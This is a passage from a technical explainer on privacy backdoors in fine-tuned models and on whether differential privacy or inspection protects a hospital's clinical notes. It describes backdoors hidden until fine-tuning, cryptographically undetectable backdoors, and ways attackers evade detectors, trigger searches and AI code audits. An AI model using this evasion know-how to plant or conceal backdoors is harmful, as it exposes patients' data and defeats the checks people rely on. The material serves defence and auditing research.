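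2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each chosen note and shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed length C. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size B and moves the weights as usual.

In symbols,

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (η/B) · (Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

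where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient.

The data trap from the earlier worked example shows the effects of clipping and noise. The trap held the input (0.2, 0.7), with weight gradients of 1.0 and 3.5 and a bias gradient of 5. These three numbers have a combined length of about 6.2, so if C is 1, clipping divides each by 6.2, giving 0.16, 0.57 and 0.81. The record is still recoverable at this point, because dividing the first two numbers by the third returns 0.2 and 0.7. Adding noise hides it. With σ = 1, typical noise might change the three numbers to −0.74, 1.27 and 0.41, and the same division gives −1.8 and 3.1. Every later step adds fresh noise to the same weights. Clipping also removes the huge gradient that would shut a trap off.

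### Why the proof doesn't use the starting weights

An attacker who designs the starting weights can choose which notes produce large gradients and which weights those gradients affect. The attacker can also make one note stand out by making all the others produce almost no gradient. The privacy proof still holds in these cases.

It takes the weights at the start of a step as given, whatever they are, and asks how far one note can move the sum of the gradients. Because of clipping, the answer is at most C. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, so one note can shift the bell curve by at most

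C / (σC) = 1/σ

standard deviations. The hospital chooses σ, and the weights don't appear in the result.

Choosing batches at random strengthens the protection, since a note has no effect on a step that leaves it out. Composition theorems then extend the limit to the whole run by adding up the privacy loss over all the steps. They hold even if each step depends on the results of earlier ones and the attacker sees every intermediate model. The limit for a single step holds for any weights, including the attacker's weights at the first step and whatever weights follow. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) accordingly states that an adversary can set the initial weights without affecting the guarantee.

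### What the proof does need

The starting weights must not depend on the private dataset. A hospital could accidentally break this condition by starting from a model it had already trained on the same notes without differential privacy. Choosing the base model that performs best on the private notes also breaks it, because the choice carries some information about the notes. Comparing the models on public or invented notes avoids this problem.

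An attacker may still know a particular note from elsewhere and train the base model on it, as Wen and colleagues did with their target records. Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals about whether the hospital used the note, but it can't remove what the base model already contains.

The software also has to clip, sample and add noise correctly. If a program clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each note's gradient, but adds only enough noise to hide one note's share of an average, a tampered model could make a single note dominate the average, and the noise would be far too weak to hide it. Sampling errors are easy to make because ordinary training software shuffles the notes and works through them in order, while the usual privacy proof assumes notes are chosen independently at random.

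*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a test that found bugs earlier tests had missed in differentially private training code. Annamalai and De Cristofaro point to faults in several implementations, including a JAX example that reused a random key.

Finally, the guarantee covers malicious weights only if the hospital can trust the code that runs during training. Li and colleagues at Nanjing University warned that hostile model code can switch the protection off. The hospital might not notice, because training software normally calculates epsilon from settings such as the noise level and the number of steps, so it could report the planned value even if the protection had stopped working.

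### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of finished models for which an attacker would conclude that Maria Lopez's note was in the training data. If it was, the probability of getting such a model is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore gives

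true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table applies this formula at a false-positive rate of 1%, with a delta of 0.00001. The last column gives the tighter limit from the exact curve for bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise.

| Epsilon | Highest true-positive rate, from the formula | Highest true-positive rate, from the Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
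| 4 | 55% | 8.1% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 25% |

Wen and colleagues' tampered ClinicalBERT gave a rate of 93% without differential privacy. With differential privacy at epsilon 1, the rate for a record that appears once could not exceed 2.7%, whatever the starting weights.

At epsilon 8, the formula gives an upper bound of 2,981%, which is no constraint, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped lowers the bound only to 99.97%.

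The formula is loose because it has to cover every procedure with a given epsilon and delta, including some that leak much more than DP-SGD at a 1% false-positive rate. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a single pair of values describes many practical training methods poorly. For Gaussian noise, the exact limit is

true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

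where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and μ is the number of standard deviations by which one record can shift the attacker's evidence. With a delta of 0.00001, epsilon 1 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27 and epsilon 8 to about 1.67. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, note that this curve is a good approximation for DP-SGD. Random batches change its shape somewhat, so a hospital should have its software compute the curve for its own settings.

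The effect of these rates on patients depends on how many people the attacker tests. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 100,000 people are in the training data. At epsilon 8 and a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker could correctly flag up to about 250 of them but would also flag 990 outsiders, so about one in five of the people flagged would be in the data. At epsilon 1, about one in fifty would be, compared with one in a hundred if the attacker flagged people at random.

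The same reasoning applies to data extraction. If S is the set of models from which the attacker extracts a patient's phone number, the probability of success is at most e^ε times what it would be without the patient's record, plus δ. A blind guess at a random ten-digit number succeeds once in ten billion attempts. At ε = 1, almost all of the limit therefore comes from δ, which allows a success rate of about one in 100,000.

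### How close tampered weights come to the limit

A proven epsilon is an upper limit on leakage, and many organizations accept a large one because they expect real attacks to fall far short of it. The proof assumes conditions unusually favourable to the attacker, in which some weight changes only if the target record is present and the attacker sees every intermediate model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that developers don't usually release intermediate models. Earlier tests with ordinary starting weights also seemed to support this expectation. According to Annamalai and De Cristofaro, at a proven epsilon of 8 these tests found leakage equivalent to an epsilon of only about 2 on the digit images of MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

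Feng and Tramèr showed that tampered weights can create conditions almost as favourable to the attacker as those the proof assumes. They used the single-record unit from their membership test. The unit's output is so large that nearly all of the target record's clipped gradient lands on the few weights connected to the unit. This happens in every batch that contains the record, and those weights otherwise receive only noise. The attacker doesn't need the intermediate models, only the total change in those weights, and can work that out from the model's scores on the target record before and after fine-tuning.

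The experiments used a small image network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with its early layers frozen. Each batch held about 500 of the 50,000 images, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows the runs that trained only the final layer. Its second and third columns are calculated from these settings and given in units of the clipping length C.

| Proven epsilon | Total push from the target record (equal to the number of epochs) | Standard deviation of the noise | Epsilon the attack reaches, as a share of the proven value |
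|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 64% |
| 3 | 27 | 52 | 73% |
| 5 | 69 | 83 | 72% |
| 8 | 156 | 125 | 72% |

The table also shows why longer training weakens the protection. The record pushes the same weights in the same direction about once per epoch, so its effect grows in proportion to the length of training. The noise partly cancels out, so it grows only with the square root of that length.

At a proven epsilon of 8, the attack reaches an epsilon of about 5.8. Including the record shifts the attacker's evidence by about 1.25 standard deviations, enough to identify roughly 14% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The Gaussian curve allows at most 25% at that rate.

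Feng and Tramèr calculated these values from the two noise distributions rather than by counting successes over many training runs. The calculation assumes that all of the target's gradient reaches the intended weights, but they measured at least 97%, which lowers the results slightly. The attack is most reliable if the attacker sets the final layer's weights, since the target's predicted class must stay the same throughout training.

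The usual defence of large epsilons therefore fails when the hospital doesn't trust the model's publisher. Feng and Tramèr cite a production federated learning system with an epsilon above 8, which they consider unsafe if the publisher is untrusted.

### Later tests with worst-case starting weights

Annamalai and De Cristofaro came to a similar conclusion without planting a special unit. They trained the starting model on images like the private ones until ordinary records produced only small gradients. On MNIST, the average length of a clipped gradient in the first step fell from 1.00 to 0.51, which made an unusual target record stand out more. They trained 100 models with the target record and 100 without it, and used the loss on that record to try to tell the two groups apart. From the error rates, they calculated the smallest epsilon consistent with the result at 95% confidence. The table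 gives averages over five runs.

| Proven epsilon | MNIST, random start | MNIST, worst-case start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, worst-case start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

At a proven epsilon of 10, leakage on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.69 to 4.96. With only 1,000 private images, it reached 6.95, so a hospital with a small dataset has even less reason to rely on leakage staying well below the proven bound.

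These starting weights came from ordinary training on related data, so a medical model published in good faith could also bring leakage closer to the limit. But the target in this test was a blank image, and most patients' notes would stand out less. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also used every record in every training step. They leave open whether a similar test could come as close to the limit with random batches.

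These epsilon estimates are probably somewhat too high, because many researchers tried several accusation thresholds on the same results and reported the one that gave the highest epsilon. Dorseuil and colleagues show that this favours thresholds that scored high by chance. In simulations where they knew the true leakage, such estimates were too high up to 19.4% of the time, although the stated confidence level allowed only 5%.

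They then repeated another of Annamalai and De Cristofaro's experiments, in which only the last layer of a larger network was trainable, with 500 models in each group. At a proven epsilon of 10, the correction lowered the measured value from 9.14 to 8.06, which is still close to the limit. At a proven epsilon of 1, the measured value fell from 0.63 to 0.16. The corrected results still support the case against large epsilons, but they provide little information about how much leaks at small ones. Feng and Tramèr avoided this problem by computing the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a sample. In the last-layer experiment, worst-case starting weights added only a little to the leakage, so a large epsilon can be risky there even if nobody has tampered with the model.

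Researchers still use worst-case starting weights to test DP-SGD. *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Alabi, 2026) combined these weights with a neural network that estimates how much the losses differ with and without the target record. It measured Rényi differential privacy, a variant that uses a kind of average over possible results, and generally found more leakage on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than earlier tests that used only the final model.

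In a shared training project, the attacker may not need worst-case weights. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* found leakage close to the proven limit on ordinary datasets when the attacker could see every update, and notes that this can apply to federated learning.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee compares datasets that differ by one record, so it weakens for information that appears in several. If the same note appears ten times, removing every copy takes ten steps, and each step can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε. At epsilon 1, ten steps allow a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the same as one step at epsilon 10. Delta also grows, from 0.00001 to about 0.13.

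The Gaussian curve gives a less extreme but still worrying result. Ten copies of a record can shift the attacker's evidence ten times as far, which raises μ from 0.27 to 2.7 and the highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives from 2.0% to about 64%. Wen and colleagues' main language test repeated each person's details ten times, so an epsilon of 1 per record would have given those people only this weaker protection.

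Protecting each note separately gives weaker protection to a patient with ten notes, since all ten can reveal the same diagnosis. Training software may also cut a long note into several pieces and treat each piece as a record. The hospital can instead protect each patient as a unit by sampling patients rather than notes, adding up the gradients from each chosen patient's notes and clipping the total to C. Alternatively, it can allow at most ten notes per patient and train with an epsilon of 0.1 per note, which gives each patient an overall epsilon of 1.

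The strength of the guarantee also depends on what the attacker is trying to learn. The usual definition compares datasets with and without a given record, which suits an attacker who wants to know whether Maria Lopez's note is in the dataset. Another attacker may already know that it is and want to learn her diagnosis. The relevant comparison is then between datasets containing different versions of her note. Replacing one version with another amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so an epsilon of 1 under the usual definition guarantees only an epsilon of 2 against this attacker. *Beyond Membership* (2025) develops tests for this kind of replacement.

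### Three email addresses at epsilon 0.05

One published result seems to contradict the theorem. Liu and colleagues took a GPT-2 trained on masked Enron emails and fine-tuned it on the original emails using DP-SGD with an epsilon of 0.05, an extremely strict setting. They report that the attacker could extract three email addresses from this model but none from a clean GPT-2 fine-tuned in the same way.

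Liu and colleagues' measure, called exposure, depends on how highly the model ranks the real address among all possible ones. For ten letters there are 26¹⁰ possibilities, or about 141 trillion, and an address that ranks first has an exposure of about 47. That is too many candidates to score, so they fitted a curve to the scores and estimated the rank from it. They counted an address as extracted if its estimated exposure was above 47. An exact exposure can't be higher than that, so the result depends on how well the curve fits at its far end.

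At epsilon 0.05, e^ε is about 1.05. If an address appeared in only one email, a model retrained without that email from the same tampered weights would have to expose the address almost as often. If the original model exposed it every time, the retrained one would still do so about 95% of the time. Fine-tuning on a single email therefore can't explain the result.

The masked emails are a more likely source. They would still have contained names and signatures, and a work email address is often based on its owner's name. The tampered model might therefore have assigned the right address a high probability before the victim trained it. In that case, the attacker could have guessed the address from the masked text and gained almost nothing from the victim's model.

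Repetition could also have contributed, because the same address can appear in many emails. An address in 100 emails would have a guarantee of only epsilon 5, which allows its probability of exposure to rise by a factor of about 148. An error in the software or the estimated ranks is also possible.

The experiment is consistent with the theorem because the two make different comparisons. The theorem compares two training runs that start from the same weights, one with a given record and one without it. Liu and colleagues trained two different sets of starting weights on the same emails, and the theorem doesn't limit how much those results can differ.

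Another of their experiments suggests that much of the apparent leakage comes from the starting weights. They fine-tuned the tampered model on the Penn Treebank, had it generate text, and measured the share of two-token sequences in that text that also appeared in the private data. The share was 91.8% at epsilon 0.05 and 92.9% at epsilon 8. If the model had mainly learned these sequences from private records, such a large increase in epsilon should have raised the share by more.

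Their membership results on the same dataset appear to slightly exceed the limit. The true-positive rate is 12.9% at a 10% false-positive rate, while the limit for epsilon 0.05 is about 10.7%. But the reported percentages imply only about 350 records, so the excess is about eight records and could easily be chance.

Liu and colleagues would have had to fine-tune the same tampered model again without any email that contained the addresses, and measure the exposure, to find out what the three emails contributed. If the exposure barely changed, the addresses came from the masked text or from a pattern in other emails. Differential privacy can't protect a hospital against either, because it limits only what the finished model reveals about each record. That limit doesn't cover a masked copy that the hospital has already published.

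## Whether inspection can find tampering designed to pass it

Differential privacy limits what a model leaks even if nobody finds the tampering. Inspection helps only if a check detects the tampering, and an adaptive attacker, who knows which checks the hospital will run, can design the tampering to pass them. Supporters of inspection and supporters of the other approaches disagree about how much less effective this would make the attack.

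For critics of inspection, it isn't enough to show that a tampered model can pass. The model must also leak much more than a clean one after the hospital has fine-tuned it. Supporters need to show either that the checks catch such models without rejecting most honest ones, or that passing costs the attacker most of the extra leakage. Let L(θ) be the amount that leaks after fine-tuning a base model θ, and suppose a check rejects every model whose suspicion score T(θ) is above a threshold τ. The most an adaptive attacker can obtain is then

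max L(θ), over all θ with T(θ) ≤ τ

The check's usefulness is the difference between this value and the maximum without a check. By this standard, a check can be useful even if it never catches anyone. A check that catches every published attack can still be nearly useless if a small change to an attack gets past it.

### Asking the model for its training queries

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a developer could expose their backdoor by asking for training queries in words similar to the secret instruction. They tried this on tampered and clean versions of Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning both on 5,000 private examples. The tampered version revealed 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% for the clean one. A developer who compared the two would have had good reason to discard the tampered model.

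Another version used a meaningless instruction made up of a few short strings of letters followed by the opening word. The developer's request now recovered only 6.2% of the queries, while the attacker, who knew the real instruction, still recovered 35.9%.

The remaining gap between 6.2% and 4.6% is about 80 queries, but a hospital couldn't safely draw a conclusion from it, because the clean model's result varies at least as much with the wording. With the attacker's original instruction, Zhang and colleagues report 5.0% for the clean model in one set of results and 9.1% in another.

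Evading this check reduced the share of recovered queries only from 39.6% to 35.9% and didn't lower the model's score on a general knowledge test. But the replies became less accurate, with the average match to real queries dropping from 29.8 to 23.4, so the attacker would have more invented queries to filter out.

Trying more wordings is unlikely to help, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token instructions. Scanners that reconstruct a trigger from the model have a better chance. If the attacker adds the second hidden response, which identifies the model, the tampering might be easier to find, because that response has a fixed output and Microsoft's scanner usually found backdoors of that kind. An attacker who expected a scan could leave that response out and rely on developers to name their base model.

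### Measuring memorization

Liu and colleagues proposed three audit measures. Only the share of records that the model continues word for word rose consistently when they tampered with GPT-2 to give it a head start, and the counts behind those shares are small. The published percentages fit datasets of about 670 emails, 2,100 medical texts and 350 Penn Treebank records. At those sizes, the tampering would have raised the number of records continued word for word from 24 to 33 for emails, from one to six for medical texts and from two to three for Treebank records.

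Liu and colleagues tried to make the tampered model look more normal by restoring the top of the network from clean GPT-2. This barely changed the measure. The counts became 32, five and three, still above those of the clean model. The change affected the attack much more, as measured by true-positive rates at 1% false positives.

| Weights the victim trains | Private data | Clean GPT-2 | Head start | Head start, top restored |
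|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapters | Enron emails | 8.5% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Small adapters | PubMed medical texts | 11.5% | 92.3% | 2.7% |
| Small adapters | Penn Treebank | 16.6% | 96.9% | 46.7% |
| LoRA | Enron emails | 3.1% | 17.4% | 8.8% |
| LoRA | PubMed medical texts | 26.6% | 52.7% | 93.9% |
| LoRA | Penn Treebank | 36.7% | 98.0% | 36.4% |
| All weights | Enron emails | 14.2% | 30.2% | 35.0% |
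| All weights | PubMed medical texts | 90.2% | 100% | 7.6% |
| All weights | Penn Treebank | 66.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

In four of the nine cases, the disguised model leaked no more than a clean one. In two others, it leaked more than the undisguised model. Some of these differences may be variation between runs, but they also mean that an attacker who doesn't know how the victim will train can't predict how the disguise will affect leakage.

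A more aggressive version of the attack passed the word-for-word measure on the emails. For this version, Liu and colleagues trained the model around a frozen random adapter, and it continued only about 17 emails word for word, fewer than clean GPT-2 did. They attribute the low count to the audit examining the main model without the adapter. A hospital could probably correct for this by attaching a random adapter of the same kind before testing. The model still differed from clean GPT-2 in the gap in perplexity between private and other records, which was −0.9 for the tampered model and −3.7 for clean GPT-2.

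None of these measures can distinguish deliberate tampering that prepares a model to memorize clinical notes from honest training on medical text. The distinction matters less to the hospital than it might seem, because a model that is ready to memorize those notes is a risk whatever its publisher intended.

### Reviewing the publisher's code

Malicious model code has also passed review. Li and colleagues ran their attack code through four static-analysis tools, which examine source code without executing it, and none raised an alert. They also had AI models audit the code, 20 times with Gemini 3 Pro and 10 times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and all 30 audits missed the theft.

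Even after thirty misses, the true detection rate could be as high as about 10% per audit, and stronger models may do better. Li and colleagues accept that a person who traced the data through the code by hand might find the attack. For most models, the hospital can avoid having to detect tampering in the publisher's code by using the standard library's code instead, but it has no such substitute for the publisher's weights.

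### Tampering that shows only after fine-tuning

A model can behave normally when the hospital tests it and start misbehaving only after the hospital trains it. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built such an attack on image models in *Poison-then-Hide*. The attack alters the model's outputs and does not target privacy. When a faint pattern called a trigger is added to an image, the model assigns that image to a class the attacker has chosen.

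The attacker trains a backdoor into the model, then trains the model to ignore the trigger before releasing it. To find a trigger that will work again after the victim fine-tunes the model, the attacker imitates the victim by fine-tuning several models on similar data. In a test with aerial photographs, the released model classified 0.01% of triggered images as the attacker's chosen class. After the victim fine-tuned it on clean photographs, it did so for 87%.

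Two detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, flagged none of the five hidden models. After fine-tuning, DECREE still flagged none. Neural Cleanse flagged one, but the attacker's target class wasn't among the five classes it ranked most suspicious. Jin and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by retraining the model to resemble a clean one. The trigger then worked less than 4% of the time, but another round of ordinary fine-tuning raised that rate to between 7% and 47%, depending on the setup.

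CLIP-Inspector, a more specialized detector designed for the image-and-text model CLIP, did much better. It flagged all five of the tampered models and largely repaired them. The attacker must also anticipate the victim's task. When Jin and colleagues prepared a model for photographs of house numbers and then fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the trigger changed only 0.04% of predictions, compared with 45% on the expected task. This requirement wouldn't protect a hospital very well, because an attacker can easily guess that hospitals train on clinical notes.

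Privacy backdoors also take effect only during fine-tuning, so testing the base model can at most reveal preparations for them. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker may be able to hide such preparations from behavioural tests, but they don't show that this is possible for a model prepared to leak the data it is fine-tuned on.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The theoretical case against inspection comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test A flags tampered and clean models almost equally often:

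|Pr[A flags a tampered model] − Pr[A flags a clean model]| ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the tester's access to the model.

Their white-box proof concerns a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x as

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

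An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a bell curve and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks the same, but in which each gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and flips the classification.

Anyone who knows k can confirm the tampering at once. Without k, telling the two distributions apart means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on such lattice problems to protect data against quantum computers. If these problems are as hard as believed, no efficient detector will work. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and leaves the training data and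 procedure unchanged. A similar proof for one-layer ReLU networks assumes that a different problem, planted clique, is hard.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version of the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. In a network with 64 input values, the secret vector flipped 87% of classifications, and over 99% after they tightened one setting. Six statistical tests found no significant difference from a clean network. But they don't claim that the underlying problem is hard at such a small size. They also didn't test an inspector who adapts to earlier results, or a model after further training.

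These results don't carry over directly to data traps, because they concern a model's classifications, not what it reveals about later training data. The white-box proof also depends on knowing how untampered weights are distributed, here a normal distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that nobody can write down such a distribution for a pretrained model, and that a signal hidden in a deep network must also pass through all the later layers.

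Tampering must also survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would. They show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so training never changes it. That would preserve an ordinary backdoor, but it would be useless for stealing training data, because the model couldn't learn anything from the hospital's notes.

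Later work extends the theory to larger models, but under strong conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can see how it works. The technique is still impractical, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the backdoor stays hidden only if honest models contain scrambled programs too. Ordinary language models don't, so a scrambled one would stand out. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern image networks and proves them undetectable in an idealized setting. For real networks this remains a conjecture, because a proof would probably require a formula for the distribution of trained weights.

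The black-box result has fewer conditions and bears more directly on the hospital's tests. Goldwasser and colleagues add a digital-signature check to a classifier, so that only inputs with a valid signature trigger the backdoor. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the tampered model differs from the original, even by reading the weights. If an attacker protected a secret extraction instruction in this way, the hospital could not find it by rewording its test prompts. The signature check itself might still be visible in the weights, because the construction is not designed to hide it there.

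### What a trusted copy and a trial run add

The white-box proofs assume that the inspector can compare the model only with the general pattern of honest models. A hospital with a trusted copy of the same model can find any changed weight by comparing the two files, regardless of the proofs' cryptographic assumptions. But the hospital is more likely to have a trusted copy of the original model and an untrusted medical edition, and comparing those only narrows the search to what the publisher changed.

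A trial fine-tuning run on invented notes measures leakage directly, so it doesn't require knowing what tampering looks like. The attacker can hide the mechanism, but the model is only useful to them if it leaks after fine-tuning. To pass the trial and leak later, the tampering would have to respond to something found only in the real notes, such as a particular patient's record.

The trial has to match the real training closely. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a tampered Qwen model for ten epochs and measured how closely its replies to the secret instruction matched real queries. It scored 10.5 after one epoch and 11.8 after two, both below the 13.4 that a clean model scored after five epochs in their main experiment. After ten epochs, the tampered model scored 62.9. A hospital that shortened the trial to save computing time could therefore miss the backdoor even if it knew the instruction.

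Even if the hospital doesn't know the instruction, it can measure what the model has memorized. It controls the finished model, so unlike an outsider, it can have the model write the user's side of a conversation. Zhang and colleagues did this to study why their attack works. The test doesn't reveal tampering, because a clean model would also reproduce many training queries. But it should give a rough idea of the most that a backdoor like theirs could expose, because the backdoor works by making the assistant's replies resemble what the model has learned about users' queries. This is a deduction from their explanation, and they didn't test it as a defence.

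### An experiment with an adaptive attacker

The published evasion tests cover only a few of the hospital's checks. Zhang and colleagues evaded one kind of question. Liu and colleagues restored part of a model but didn't train it to score well on their measures. Wei's five variants of NeuroImprint, two of which escaped the detector for duplicate rows, come closest to an adaptive test of a weight check. No published test appears to cover data traps redesigned to avoid large weights and blocks of zeros, or any privacy backdoor designed to pass a trial run. It is therefore unclear whether such traps would still capture records and how much accuracy the model would lose.

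An experiment could settle much of this by giving attackers full knowledge of the checks. The organizers would choose the checks and set their thresholds using honest medical models, so that the checks reject no more than, say, 5% of those models. Several teams would then receive the checks, the thresholds and public clinical text, and try to build models that pass and still leak. Other teams would build honest medical models from the same text. Inspectors would examine all the teams' models without knowing which were honest, and run trials with invented notes that no team had seen.

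The organizers would then fine-tune every model, including the rejected ones, on the same private notes, and each attacking team would use its own secrets to extract what it could. The main result would be how much more the tampered models that passed inspection leak than honest medical models, which are the right baseline because they also leak more than general models. If inspection rejected 50 out of 50 tampered models, the true share that could pass might still be as high as about 6%.

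The experiment would need several rounds, and after each one the attackers would learn why their models failed. Zhang and colleagues turned an obvious detection into a result that looked almost clean by changing only the wording of their instruction.

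## Whether cheaper measures can replace differential privacy

If a tampered model can pass inspection, the hospital has to limit what leaks during training. Differential privacy provably limits this leakage but lowers accuracy. LoRA, lower numerical precision, frozen layers and loss masking have much smaller drawbacks, and many organizations already use some of them to save memory. *LoRA-Leak* (2025), a study of membership inference attacks, notes that recent work had suggested LoRA protects fine-tuning data from these attacks because it trains so few weights. Zhang and colleagues consider differential privacy far from practical because of its cost.

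A cheaper measure could replace differential privacy if a tampered model leaked no more private data with it than with differential privacy, at the same task performance. None of the main studies of tampered models makes that comparison, so the evidence consists of separate results on different models and data.

### Three studies of LoRA

Wen and colleagues tested the widest range of measures. They repeated their GPT-Neo-125M test with each one, using Wikipedia text mixed with personal details. The table shows the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, the AUC, and the tampered model's loss on test text, where lower is better.

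| How the victim trains or serves the model | Rate, clean | Rate, tampered | AUC, clean | AUC, tampered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.049 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.995 | 3.19 |
| All weights, with noise added to the word embeddings | 0.048 | 0.725 | 0.834 | 0.987 | 3.19 |
| LoRA | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.613 | 0.943 | 3.38 |
| LoRA on an 8-bit model | 0.018 | 0.065 | 0.605 | 0.837 | 3.43 |
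| LoRA on a 4-bit model | 0.016 | 0.049 | 0.583 | 0.704 | 3.43 |
| All weights, then rounding to 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.696 | 0.849 | 0.988 | Not reported |
| All weights, then rounding to 4 bits | 0.045 | 0.150 | 0.785 | 0.879 | 3.58 |
| All weights, showing only the top five probabilities | 0.028 | 0.448 | 0.689 | 0.971 | 3.19 |
| All weights, with a watermark in the output | 0.048 | 0.713 | 0.838 | 0.987 | Not reported |

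LoRA cut the rate from 0.874 to 0.326, but a tampered model trained with LoRA still exposed far more members than a clean model trained in full. LoRA also lowered the loss by only 0.61 from its starting value of 3.99, about three quarters of the 0.80 reduction from full training.

Zhang and colleagues found that LoRA gave almost no protection. They scored how closely extracted queries matched real ones from Dolly, a set of general instructions, on a scale where 100 means identical.

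| Measure | Model | Clean, without the measure | Tampered, without it | Tampered, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4 | 29.8 | 30.6 |
| LoRA | Llama 3.1-8B | 14.4 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| Rounding to 8 bits after training | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits after training | Llama 3.1-8B | 14.4 | 43.3 | 46.3 |
| Adding 1,000 examples of refusals | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4 | 29.8 | 33.9 |
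| Adding 1,000 examples of refusals | Llama 3.1-8B | 14.4 | 43.3 | 39.8 |
| Leaving queries out of the loss | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4 | 29.8 | 5.2 |

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which weights of GPT-2 to train. The next table gives the AUC of their membership attack after 20 epochs. "Top restored" means the attacker reset the top of the tampered network to its clean values before releasing it.

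| Weights trained | Enron, clean | Enron, tampered | Enron, top restored | PubMed, clean | PubMed, tampered | PubMed, top restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.916 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.729 |
| Top layers only | 0.573 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.566 | 0.988 | 0.954 |
| Small adapters | 0.812 | 0.929 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.996 | 0.607 |
| LoRA | 0.760 | 0.938 | 0.814 | 0.866 | 0.941 | 0.997 |
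| Biases only | 0.581 | 0.762 | 0.591 | 0.551 | 0.760 | 0.612 |

LoRA lowered the AUC on the emails from 0.916 to 0.760 when the model was clean, but only from 0.965 to 0.938 when the model had been tampered with, so the tampering removed most of the benefit.

### Why the LoRA results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The tampered LoRA models of Wen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues have almost equal AUCs, at 0.943 and 0.938 on the emails. LoRA mainly reduced the number of members the attacker could identify with few false positives, which AUC barely reflects. Liu and colleagues also saw this drop on the emails, where the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 30.2% with full training to 17.4% with LoRA.

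How much the model learned probably matters more. Liu and colleagues trained LoRA with a learning rate 50 times the one they used for full training. After 20 epochs, the tampered LoRA model predicted held-out emails almost as well as the fully trained one, with a perplexity of 17.1 compared with 16.7. Wen and colleagues report only one learning rate for fine-tuning, 0.00005. If they used it for LoRA too, the added matrices may have changed too little to memorize much, which would fit the higher loss.

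Results on untampered models are similar. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) found that LoRA can reduce leakage, but it also reduces model capacity and slows convergence. Leakage from the study's largest model, with 13 billion parameters, rose right after training, while leakage from the 8-billion-parameter model rose later. A short test on a small model could therefore make LoRA look safer than it is.

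The attacks also depend on the victim's training in different ways. The attack by Wen and colleagues requires the model to partly forget target records that aren't in the private data. LoRA changes the model less, so the model probably forgets less. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the frozen weights already contain the response to the secret instruction, and LoRA only has to learn the new queries. NeuroImprint doesn't depend on how the victim trains the main model. Shi and colleagues note that the attack still works when a participant applies LoRA to every transformer block, as long as gradients reach the storage layer.

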